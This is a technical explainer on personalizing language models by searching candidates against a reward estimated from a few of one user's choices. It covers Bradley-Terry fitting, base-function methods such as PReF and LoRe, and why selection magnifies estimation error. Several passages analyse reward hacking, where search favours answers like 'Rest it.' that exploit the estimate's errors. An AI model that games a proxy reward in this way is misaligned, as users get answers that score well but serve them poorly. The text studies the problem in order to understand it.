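# Overoptimization when a language model is steered by a reward estimated from a few user choices

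## Background: steering a language model with one user's choices

Personalizing a language model means adjusting its answers to suit one user. One way is to ask the user to choose between two answers a few times, use those choices to estimate a *reward* (a number for how well an answer suits that user), and then search possible answers for one with a high estimated reward. The estimate is based on very little data, but the search can be as extensive as the available computing power allows. *Overoptimization* occurs when further searching finds answers with a higher estimated reward that the user likes no better, or likes less.

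Developers more often fit a single reward to everybody. They collect choices from many people and use them to train a pooled reward model, a program (usually a language model itself) that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates the drawback with two users, one who prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another who prefers the reverse. A shared reward averages their preferences, so it gives both answers about the same score and satisfies neither user.

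### Ten choices and a score

Suppose a user compares ten pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, and she picks the one she prefers. In eight pairs, she picks the shorter answer. A program must then use these ten picks to score answers she has never seen.

The usual link between picks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 as a general model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has some reward r for the user, and that her picks follow the rewards only up to chance:

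P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. If answer A has a reward of 1.5 and answer B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the probability that she picks A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5, and if A's reward is higher by 3, it is about 0.95.

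The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 0.73. Comparisons between answers to one prompt therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant, which can vary from prompt to prompt, as Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. If an answer to a question about mortgages scores 2 and an answer to a question about dogs scores 1, we can't tell from the scores which answer pleased her more. The constant doesn't affect comparisons within a single prompt, because it changes every answer's score by the same amount.

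To fit the reward, the program finds the scores that make the user's ten picks most probable under the formula. Ten picks are too few to learn from scratch what a good answer looks like, so most methods also use other people's choices. For instance, a method can learn a handful of scoring functions from many users, then estimate only how much weight to give each one for this user. The result of the fit is the *estimated reward*, which the program can compute for any answer. The *true reward* is how well the answer actually suits the user.

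She then asks a new question, such as how to treat a sprained ankle. The language model generates N different answers, called candidates. The program scores each candidate and shows her only the one with the highest estimated reward.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, ran a human study close to this case. They recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT (their breakdown of the results covers 25). Each volunteer chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts, and the researchers used the first 15 choices to fit that volunteer's reward. On the other 15 prompts, one answer was the ordinary output of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other was a personalized version. The researchers had GPT-4o revise the ordinary answer many times in randomly assigned styles, and kept the revision that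 best matched the fitted reward. The volunteers preferred the personalized answers 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. Some preferred them almost always, and others were close to indifferent. A reward fitted to 15 choices can therefore carry information about a person's preferences. The researchers did not vary the number of revisions, so the study doesn't show whether choosing from more of them would have pleased the volunteers more or less.

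### Three ways to search

The *reference model*, an ordinary language model not adjusted to this user, supplies the candidates. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The search methods below all shift probability toward answers with a high estimated reward without changing the model's parameters.

*Best-of-N*, the procedure used in the sprained-ankle case, draws N candidates independently from the reference model, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 1, it is the same as sampling from the reference model. Increasing N can only raise the expected score of the returned answer.

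*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced *soft best-of-N*, which draws the same N candidates but picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/temperature). The temperature sets how much the scores matter. For three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives chances of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.25, the method picks the top-scoring candidate 98% of the time, and as the temperature falls toward zero it becomes plain best-of-N. At 10, the chances are 37%, 33% and 30%, which is nearly the same as ignoring the scores. The symbol λ stands for the temperature in the original paper but for its inverse in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025), so a larger λ makes the scores matter less in the first paper and more in the second.

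*Reward-guided decoding* applies the reward while the answer is being written. A language model builds its text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the method in *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) takes the tokens that the model rates most likely to come next and computes the reward for the text so far with each of them attached. It then multiplies that reward by a weight w and adds the result to the model's own score for the token. The simplest version adds the token with the highest total to the text and repeats the process. If the model scores "Certainly" at 2.0 and "Sure" at 1.6, while the rewards are 0.2 and 0.8, then a weight of 1.5 gives totals of 2.3 and 2.8, and the answer begins with "Sure". With w = 0 the reward has no influence. (Khanov and colleagues use k for the number of tokens they consider at each step, 10 in their main experiments, not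 for the number of choices a user has made.) ARGS and best-of-N were still standard points of comparison in 2026, for example in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026).

### Why search instead of retraining

A service could in principle train a separate model for every user, but the first obstacle is getting enough data from each one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model on people's choices, typically takes thousands of comparisons, as Shenfeld and colleagues note. When they trained a reward model on one user's answers alone, it needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. Few people will answer that many. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this sparsity as typical of personalization, where one person's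 interactions with a system are often too few for it to learn anything meaningful.

Fine-tuning for each user also requires training and storing a separate model per user, and retraining it whenever the estimate of the user's taste changes. Khanov and colleagues give this retraining as their main argument for working at decoding time, where a new reward takes effect with the next answer. Sometimes retraining is impossible. In their human study, Shenfeld and colleagues selected answers from a pool because they could not fine-tune GPT-4o.

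Retraining may also be unnecessary. Ma and colleagues drew pools of candidates from a model with 7 billion parameters and selected the one that best matched what the user had actually written, according to the evaluation measure. No real system could select this way, but the match kept improving as the pool grew. The model could evidently already produce well-suited answers, and the difficulty was recognizing them.

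Search uses extra compute on every question. Best-of-N generates N answers to show one, and Ma and colleagues found that scoring a pool of answers with an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about as much compute as generating them.

### Measuring how hard a search pushes

For best-of-N the obvious measure of search strength is N. Reward-guided decoding has no N, and soft best-of-N has a temperature as well, so researchers commonly use a quantity that applies to all of them, the Kullback-Leibler or *KL divergence* between the steered distribution of answers and the reference model's:

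KL = the average of ln(p_steered(y) / p_reference(y)), taken over answers y from the steered distribution.

The KL divergence is zero when steering changes nothing. If every answer the steered system returns is ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, the KL divergence is ln 10, about 2.3. A small value is generally good because it implies that the steered system keeps most of the reference model's abilities.

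For best-of-N, the KL divergence from the reference model is ln N − (N−1)/N. The derivation ranks all possible answers by estimated reward and gives each a position u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Single draws from the reference model are spread evenly over that range, with density 1. The best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1), which is concentrated near the top. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-N draws, or ln N plus (N−1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/N, which gives the formula. The result is about 1.4 for N = 10, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, so ten times the computation adds only a little over 2.

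Many papers have treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound and can be loose. Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Best-of-N can at most make the better one certain, which doubles its probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The bound is loose when the same answer is likely to appear more than once among the N draws. For answers of a paragraph or more, where no exact wording is probable, the bound is close to the true value as long as N is not enormous.

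KL divergence is a good measure of search strength within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-N before the answers either improve or deteriorate. They also point out that some changes to a model raise the KL divergence without affecting reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and barely raise it.

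### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

In a 1975 remark about monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The remark has since become the general adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," known as Goodhart's law.

In the sprained-ankle case, the measure is the estimated reward, which mostly reflects this user's tendency to pick short answers. The highest-scoring of ten candidates may well be a brief set of instructions that she is pleased with. A thousand candidates may include one that consists only of the words "Rest it." As the shortest, it could well score highest, but it is of little use to her. Her ten picks didn't show when an answer becomes too short, because none of the pairs contained one as short as this. Random errors in the scores can also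 lead to a poor choice, even without a systematic fault like this one, because the highest-scoring of many candidates is likely to be one whose score is too high.

Gao and colleagues apply the term overoptimization to the point where further optimization against a learned reward starts to hurt the true objective. Here the term also covers the milder case in which the estimated reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls, because a service then pays for search that doesn't benefit the user. *Reward hacking* usually means gaining estimated reward through its errors, as the two-word answer does. Khalaf and colleagues define it more narrowly, as the existence of a threshold of search strength beyond which the true reward declines while the estimated reward and the KL divergence continue to increase. Their analysis also allows the true reward to improve throughout, fall from the start, or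 fall and then recover, depending on how the two rewards relate.

Observing these patterns requires knowing the true reward, but asking a person to judge a thousand answers to every prompt is impractical, so experiments use a stand-in. Gao and colleagues use a large reward model in place of the human. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) call the user's real preference unobservable and instead measure how much a candidate's wording overlaps with the text the user wrote for the same task. Ma and colleagues do the same. A candidate can share few words with that text and still delight the user, so a stall or fall in a curve of these scores tells us more directly about the stand-in than about the user.

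The method depends on two numbers: k, the number of choices the user has made, and N, the number of candidates. In the example k was 10, and in the study with volunteers it was 15. Raising k improves the estimate but requires more patience from the user. It is much easier to raise N, which takes only more computation, but this puts more weight on the estimate without improving it. A larger k doesn't correct for choices that are themselves misleading, as when a user picks the answer that flatters her over the one that would have helped.

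## Estimating a user's reward from a few choices

### Too many weights for ten choices

A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer. The language model converts a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The extra layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the score. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model whose embeddings contain 4,096 numbers, so a developer who fits only the extra layer to one user still has 4,096 weights to find.

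Ten choices can't determine the weights. Each choice only requires that the chosen answer score higher than the rejected one. With so many weights, some setting will almost always satisfy all ten requirements, and another setting would fit if the user had made the opposite choice in every pair. So a perfect fit is no evidence that the weights describe the user's preferences, and the many settings that fit perfectly will predict different choices for the next pair. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each user on 5 to 40 choices, they got the best results by freezing the language model entirely, since training all of it on so little data can overfit severely. Even then, the reward models performed poorly and needed the 500 comparisons mentioned earlier to reach their full accuracy.

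An alternative, PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), matched these models with about one twenty-fifth of the data. It learns from other people's choices which differences between answers matter to people, and uses the new user's choices only to estimate how much each difference matters to her.

### Base reward functions and user weights

PReF gives each user a reward of the form

r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_J φ_J(x, y),

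where x is the prompt and y the answer. The φ's are base reward functions, which are the same for everyone, and the λ's are the user weights. If φ₁ measures brevity, a user who likes short answers has a positive λ₁ and a user who likes long ones has a negative λ₁. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a choice becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(λ·(φ(A) − φ(B))),

where the dot means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding up the products. Shenfeld and colleagues used six base functions on one dataset and eight on another.

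PReF learns the base functions from users' choices, so nobody has to specify them in advance. The choices can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, where each filled cell records the user's pick. If people's tastes differ in only a few ways, a few numbers for each user and a few for each pair will reproduce most of the table. Finding those numbers is called matrix factorization.

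PReF starts with singular value decomposition, a standard method for approximating a table in this way, which gives a first estimate of the user weights and of the scores for each pair. It then trains a neural network to predict the scores from the text, so that it can also score answers that were not in the table. Finally, it adjusts the network and the weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This last step can end at many different solutions that no small adjustment can improve, and some of them are poor, so the result depends on the starting point. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random values, the results varied much more from run to run.

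The factorization is not unique. Doubling every base function and halving every user weight leaves all the rewards unchanged, and so does mixing the base functions together and adjusting the weights to compensate. PReF sets the scale by penalizing large weights, but a single base function may not match any trait a person would name. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the main directions in which the learned scores varied, and its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

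Learning the base functions this way requires several users to judge the same pairs, but few existing datasets include such overlapping judgments. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o simulate the users. In one dataset, 84 simulated users each had two preferences, drawn from seven traits such as length, formality and humour, and all of them judged answers to the same 100 prompts. The other dataset used the profiles of 1,500 participants in PRISM, a collection of real people's ratings of answers from 21 language models, but GPT-4o simulated their choices.

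For a new user, the base functions stay fixed and the program fits only the J weights. If d₁ is φ(chosen) − φ(rejected) for her first choice, and so on up to d_k, the program finds the weights that maximize

ln sigmoid(λ·d₁) + … + ln sigmoid(λ·d_k) − (β/2)(λ₁² + … + λ_J²).

The logarithms measure how probable her choices are under the weights. The last term is a regularizer, a penalty that pulls the weights toward zero, and β sets its strength. This is ordinary regularized logistic regression, which has a single best solution that a computer can find quickly. PReF also picks each question based on her earlier answers.

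### A worked example with five choices

Suppose the two base functions are brevity and formality. The user sees five pairs of answers. In each pair, the shorter answer scores 1 higher on brevity, and both answers are equally formal. If she picks the shorter answer in four of the five pairs, the best fit without a regularizer has a brevity weight λ₁ that satisfies sigmoid(λ₁) = 0.8, so λ₁ = ln 4, or about 1.39.

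Now suppose she picks the shorter answer all five times. The probability of her choices is sigmoid(λ₁) to the fifth power, which is 0.21 for a weight of 1, 0.78 for a weight of 3 and 0.9998 for a weight of 10. A larger weight always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit. With a regularizer, it stops where a further increase would cost more in penalty than it gains in fit, and that point depends on β:

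| β | Estimated weight on brevity | Predicted chance that she picks the shorter answer in a sixth such pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 2.82 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 4.67 | 99% |

Her choices are the same in all three rows. They show that she prefers shorter answers, but the estimate of how strongly she prefers them comes largely from β. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't affect plain best-of-N, because the same candidate still scores highest, but it does affect the other search methods. Tripling the weights has the same effect as dividing the temperature in soft best-of-N by three, or tripling the weight w in reward-guided decoding.

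None of the five pairs differed in formality, so every value of λ₂ fits her choices equally well. The regularizer sets λ₂ to zero, which amounts to assuming that she doesn't care about formality. Suppose she dislikes formal answers, and her true weights are 1 for brevity and −2 for formality. Candidate A has a brevity of 2 and a formality of 1.5, and candidate B has a brevity of 1 and a formality of 0. A will have a higher estimated reward than B, but its true reward is −1, while B's is 1.

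Traits that occur together cause a similar problem. If the shorter answer in each pair had also been less formal by 1, her choices would have depended only on the difference λ₁ − λ₂. With β = 1, the fit gives brevity a weight of 0.82 and formality a weight of −0.82, though she may care about only one of them. The fitted reward therefore scores a short, formal answer the same as a long, casual one, and we can't tell from such choices which she would prefer.

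### How well PReF works

On the dataset with 84 simulated users, PReF scored 77% after 5 choices from a new user, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. In their table, Shenfeld and colleagues label these figures as win rates against the unpersonalized model's answers, judged by a language model. In their text, they describe the measure as AUC, which rates how well the reward predicts the user's choices. Either way, most of the improvement came within the first ten choices.

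For the PRISM-based users, the paper reports win rates of 76.7% after 5 choices and 80.2% after 10, again with a language model as the judge. PRISM participants had also written instructions for how a model should behave, and answers generated from those instructions won only 61.9% of the time. So a few choices were more useful than the users' written instructions, at least when a language model stood in for the users.

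These tests suit the method because a few weights can easily describe simulated users with two stated preferences. The 67% win rate with the 28 volunteers is stronger evidence, because the base functions came entirely from simulated users but real people judged the answers. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest the volunteers who were close to indifferent may have cared about something outside the seven traits.

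### How other methods fill the gaps

Any method that estimates a reward from a few choices needs assumptions to fill in what the choices don't show. In the example, the choices don't show how strongly the user prefers brevity, or anything about the user's preferences on formality.

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, also adds up weighted base functions, but it requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, so the estimate can't grow without limit. After five picks of the shorter answer, all the weight goes to brevity and none to formality. A user who likes long answers can't have a negative weight on brevity, so LoRe can serve her only if some other base function rewards length. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 1,000 simulated new users with nine choices each. It predicted 93% of their preferences, compared with 86% for a pooled reward model. Those users' rewards were weighted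 sums of ten existing reward models, the form LoRe assumes, and each choice was between a user's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers.

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) combines complete reward models instead of separate traits. Its method, HyRe, attaches 100 small output layers, or heads, to one language model and trains them all on the same pooled choices. The heads start from different random values and come to disagree wherever the data allow more than one interpretation. For a new user, HyRe weights each head in proportion to e^(−m), where m is the number of her choices that the head predicts wrongly. After five choices, a head with no mistakes has e² (about 7.4) times the weight of a head with two. The heads that predicted her taste for brevity then mainly determine the score for formality.

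HyRe needs no record of who made which choice in the training data. Lee and colleagues tested it mostly on groups of similar tasks instead of individual people. On the benchmark RewardBench, the smaller of their two models was 87.1% accurate with equal weights, 86.5% after one example, 88.5% after five and 89.7% after ten. The first example also made results slightly worse when they used the reward to select summaries.

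Meta reward modeling (MRM), which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *One Adapts to Any*, replaces the pull toward zero with a pull toward a typical user. During training, MRM treats each known user as if she were new. It starts from a shared set of weights, adjusts them in one step using a tenth of her choices, and checks the result on the rest. It then changes the shared starting weights and the base functions so that this single step works better, giving extra importance to the users it predicts worst. After training, it makes the same kind of small adjustment for a new user. In the example, the weight on formality would stay at its starting value because none of the user's choices gives a reason to change it.

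*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a mixture of a few prototypes learned from all users. One version represents the user by an ideal point and gives an answer a higher reward the closer it lies to that point. Such a reward can in principle peak at a moderate length, whereas a positive weight on brevity favours ever shorter answers. The other version scores answers with a weighted sum, much as LoRe does, and predicted 92% of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts with ten choices from each new user. In that dataset, however, one group of users always prefers the longer summary and another the shorter, so ten choices only had to show which group a user belonged to. When Bose and colleagues tested PAL on real annotators' choices between such summaries, it predicted 64% to 65% of new users' preferences, even with 50 choices from each.

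Some methods, such as variational preference learning (VPL), estimate a new user's reward without fitting anything to that user. In VPL, which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, one neural network converts a user's choices into a short list of numbers, and a shared reward model takes those numbers as an extra input. VPL works only if the first network has learned from enough users to interpret a new user's choices. In Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, VPL did slightly better than PReF after 5 choices (78% against 77%), but it reached only 80% after 10 choices and was still at 80% after 20. Bose and colleagues likewise found that VPL's numbers for a user changed little as she made more choices.

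An even simpler approach is to put the user's past choices in the prompt of a reward model trained to use them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether such models learn from which answer the user picked. They swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in the past choices, so that the prompt described a user with the opposite tastes. On average, 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models did use the examples. On one dataset, including them raised a model's accuracy on its training data from 50% to 99.8%, but its accuracy on new pairs was only about 52%, barely better than chance. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before.

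FSPO (few-shot preference optimization), which Anikait Singh and colleagues introduced in 2025, also adapts to a user from a few examples. Cai and colleagues point out that it trains the language model that writes the answers, whereas the methods above fit a separate reward.

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), which slightly changes the reward model's parameters for each choice. In the simplified, single-layer case they analyse, a new answer gains score for resembling answers the user chose and loses score for resembling those she rejected, with resemblance measured on the network's internal numbers. Swapping all the "chosen" and "rejected" labels exactly reverses this adjustment. In experiments with full models, swapping the labels changed 78% of the correct predictions, compared with 14% for models that only read the choices in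 the prompt.

P-TTT was also the most accurate method tested. With a small model and one set of constructed users, it predicted 75% of preferences correctly, compared with 70% for MRM, 53% for past choices in the prompt and 50% for a pooled model. All three datasets use constructed or simulated users, so we don't yet know whether the gains extend to real people.

Two groups of researchers have tested several of these methods on PRISM's original choices, which came from real people. In both tests, roughly half of the participants were new to the method, and each new participant supplied only about four choices for the fit. The table shows the share of the new participants' other choices that each method predicted correctly.

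| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 61.0% | 64.2% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 64.0% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% |
| MRM | not tested | 64.9% |

LoRe is ten percentage points ahead of the pooled model in its developers' test but about one point behind in the other test. Neither paper explains the difference. MRM leads the pooled model by under one point, or by one point when it uses embeddings from a newer reward model. With so few choices from each person, it is unclear whether personalization improves predictions much.

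### Accuracy on a 2026 benchmark

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to meet these criteria and another to avoid them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, although the second kind scored somewhat lower. The gap was far larger on the personal criteria, where the first kind scored about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

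The best reward model Ma, Gao and colleagues tested was Gemini-3-Flash, which picked the preferred answer in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject, without any information about the user. They attribute this accuracy to the overlap between users' personal criteria and what most people want, such as clear structure and practical advice. When they gave the model the user's criteria and profile, its accuracy rose to 98% to 99%. The test used models available by early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

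The difficulty was finding out what the user wanted. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt of an ordinary reward model made it less accurate. A separate model trained to predict the user's criteria from those questions recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level. The benchmark has only one question per user, so it doesn't test learning from a few choices, and methods such as VPL and PAL had to use a description of the user instead. With this change, VPL was right in 58% to 67% of pairs without a persona summary, and PAL did no better than chance.

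### Three sources of error

The estimated reward can differ from the user's true reward because her choices are noisy, because the base functions don't capture everything she values, or because the answers she compared differ from those the program later scores. Only the error from noise reliably shrinks as she makes more choices.

The estimate is noisy because even a user with stable tastes sometimes picks the answer that suits her less. A user who picks the shorter answer 80% of the time in the long run has a 33% chance of picking it every time in five choices, which gives the unlimited estimate described above. She also has a 6% chance of picking it twice or less, which gives an estimate that she prefers long answers. When the number of choices, k, is moderately large, the standard error of her estimated weight on brevity is about 2.5/√k, or 0.56 for 20 choices and 0.28 for 80.

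An average can hide very poor estimates for some users. MRM predicted only about 38% of choices for the tenth of PRISM users it served worst, which is worse than guessing. Chance probably explains some of these low scores, since each user had only a few test choices, but Cai and colleagues found that other methods did even worse on this group.

The base functions may also miss something the user cares about. If she values answers that cite sources and no base function measures this, no set of weights can express it, however many choices she makes. The fit may instead give weight to a trait that often accompanies citations, such as formality. Learning more base functions helps but leaves more weights to estimate from the same choices. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six base functions when each PRISM-based user supplied 40 choices. HyRe has the same limitation. Lee and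 colleagues note that reweighting the heads can't recover a preference that no combination of them represents.

Some preferences may be too specific to capture with a short list of general traits. In one case from Personalized RewardBench, a user with a problem at work wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor. Fixed weights on traits like brevity and formality can't represent that preference, which is specific to the question.

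Finally, the candidates may be unlike anything the user compared. In the worked example, the short answers were shorter by 1, and the fitted reward rises by the same amount for each further unit of brevity, whether or not she would like the answer more. This is how "Rest it." could win in the sprained-ankle case. The network that computes the base functions can also be inaccurate on kinds of text that were rare in its training data. Most of the accuracy figures above don't reflect this problem, because the researchers tested each method on pairs from the same source as the choices they fitted it to.

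Ma, Gao and colleagues checked how accuracy on pairs relates to the result of a search. They had six reward models each select the best of 16 candidates from a small language model, and a larger language model then graded the selected answers against the user's criteria. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on the benchmark, 54% on average, selected the second-best answers, while one with 66% accuracy selected the worst. The ranking of the models by accuracy and their ranking by the quality of the selected answers had a correlation of only 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to judge a reward by its accuracy on pairs alone if a program will search with it.

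## How selecting the top-scoring answer magnifies estimation error

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three answers would suit a user equally well, so each has a true reward of zero. A program estimates each reward with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the program will on average overestimate the reward of the answer it picks by 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimated value will on average be worth less than its estimate.

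The shortfall grows with the number of options. When all the answers are equally good, it is 1.54 standard deviations of the error with 10 answers, 2.51 with 100, and 3.24 with 1,000. It shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best one then often scores highest because it is better. In a correction to their original figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the shortfall for three options at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, and at 0.21 when they are two apart. The best option scores highest 73% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second.

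An overstated score doesn't necessarily harm the user. In the example with three equal answers, she loses nothing because no better answer was available. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments after a randomized experiment, similarly points out that regret, the loss from not picking the best option, depends only on which option the experimenter picks and not on its estimated value.

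The overstatement matters when a service uses the size of the score to make decisions, such as whether further search is worthwhile or whether to replace the ordinary answer with a personalized one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows how a rule for deciding whether to make a replacement adds to the bias. Suppose a change makes a system worse by an amount e, and the error in measuring its effect is normally distributed with a standard deviation of e. If the system keeps such changes only when they appear to help, the average error among the kept changes is about 1.53e, so these harmful changes look like improvements of about half of e on average.

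### The gain depends on a correlation

One source of error in a reward estimated from a user's choices is the user weights. A wrong weight applies to every candidate but distorts their scores by different amounts. If the weight on formality is too high, the most formal candidates' scores are inflated the most. The error also persists from one prompt to the next, so the user may get poorly chosen answers every time.

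A simplified case shows what selection does with such errors. Suppose the base function scores φ vary across candidates as independent standard normal variables (bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The true reward is λ*·φ and the estimated reward is λ̂·φ, where λ* stands for the user's true weights and λ̂ for the fitted ones. If we measure each reward in units of its own standard deviation and call the estimated one z, then

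true reward = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·w,

where w is another standard normal variable, independent of z, and ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. This correlation equals the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights:

ρ = λ*·λ̂ / (|λ*||λ̂|),

where |λ| is the length of the list, or the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest z. The average of that z is m(N), the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Selection pays no attention to w, so w still averages zero. On average, then, the selected candidate's true reward exceeds a random candidate's by

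gain = ρ·m(N),

in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Correlation ρ | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect estimate) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 2.59 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| −0.2 | −0.31 | −0.50 | −0.65 |

For large N, m(N) grows roughly like √(2 ln N), so each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds less than the one before. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, find the same rate of growth in a similar linear model. A poor estimate with a correlation of 0.4 needs almost 600 candidates to match what a correlation of 0.8 achieves with 10.

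If ρ is positive, the true reward keeps rising as N grows, only more slowly than it would with a perfect estimate. If ρ is negative, meaning the fitted weights point more than 90 degrees away from the true ones, the true reward falls from the second candidate onward. Noise in the weights therefore doesn't make the true reward rise and then fall. An average over users can hide these losses. If half the users have a correlation of 0.4 and the other half −0.2, the average gain rises with N while the second half get steadily worse answers.

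The estimated reward overstates the gain from selecting the top-scoring answer. If it equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, only a fraction ρ² of the estimated gain is real, where ρ is the correlation between the estimated and true rewards. Gao and colleagues write this fraction as Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)), where X is the true reward and Z the noise. With a correlation of 0.65 and 100 candidates, the estimated gain is about 3.9 standard deviations of the true reward, and the true gain is about 1.6. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* equates this rule with the breeder's equation, which animal and plant breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. Gao and colleagues note that if this kind of noise were the only error, the true reward would rise whenever the estimated reward did.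 In their experiments the true reward can fall as the estimated reward rises, so some other kind of error must be involved.

### How the correlation depends on the number of choices

Fitting a linear reward is a form of logistic regression, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), so standard theory gives a rough formula for ρ. Suppose each pair the user judges consists of two random candidates, and her true weights have length 1, which means she picks the better answer about 73% of the time. With k choices, the error in each fitted weight has a variance of about 2.75/k. An error along the direction of the true weights only makes them all larger or smaller, which doesn't change the ranking of the candidates. Errors in the other J − 1 directions do change it, where J is the number of base functions, and the correlation is roughly

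ρ ≈ 1/√(1 + 2.75(J − 1)/k).

| Base functions J | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 | k = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The formula assumes many choices per weight, so the figures for k = 10 are somewhat too high. A heavily regularized fit amounts to adding up the differences between chosen and rejected answers. For ten choices and six base functions, it gives an average correlation of about 0.57, compared with 0.65 from the formula. With this fit, the estimated weights point the wrong way for about 9% of users after five choices, 3% after ten, and under 1% after twenty. Weaker preferences are harder to learn because the choices are noisier. If the user's true weights were half as large, the formula would give a correlation of about 0.43 for ten choices and six base functions.

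Traits that the base functions leave out lower the correlation further. If the base functions account for 64% of the variance in the true reward and the rest is unrelated to them, ρ can't exceed √0.64, or 0.8, and every figure in the table must be multiplied by 0.8. Adding base functions raises this limit but can lower the correlation when the user has made few choices. Suppose 6 functions capture 64% of the variance and 20 functions capture 81%. After ten choices, the correlation is about 0.52 with 6 functions and about 0.36 with 20. Using 20 functions gives a higher correlation only after more than a hundred choices.

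Without base functions, such a small number of choices would be nearly useless on a new prompt. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) analyse a model in which the rewards of different answers are independent, so comparing some answers gives no information about any others. They prove that with M comparisons the gain can't exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), however hard the search, where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to the prompt. With ten comparisons and p = 0.001, the limit is 0.2σ.

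### A user who likes brevity up to a point

The true reward can rise and then fall if the fitted reward has the wrong shape. Let s be an answer's brevity, in standard deviations from the typical length, so that s follows a standard normal distribution across candidates. Suppose the user's true reward is

s − 0.25s².

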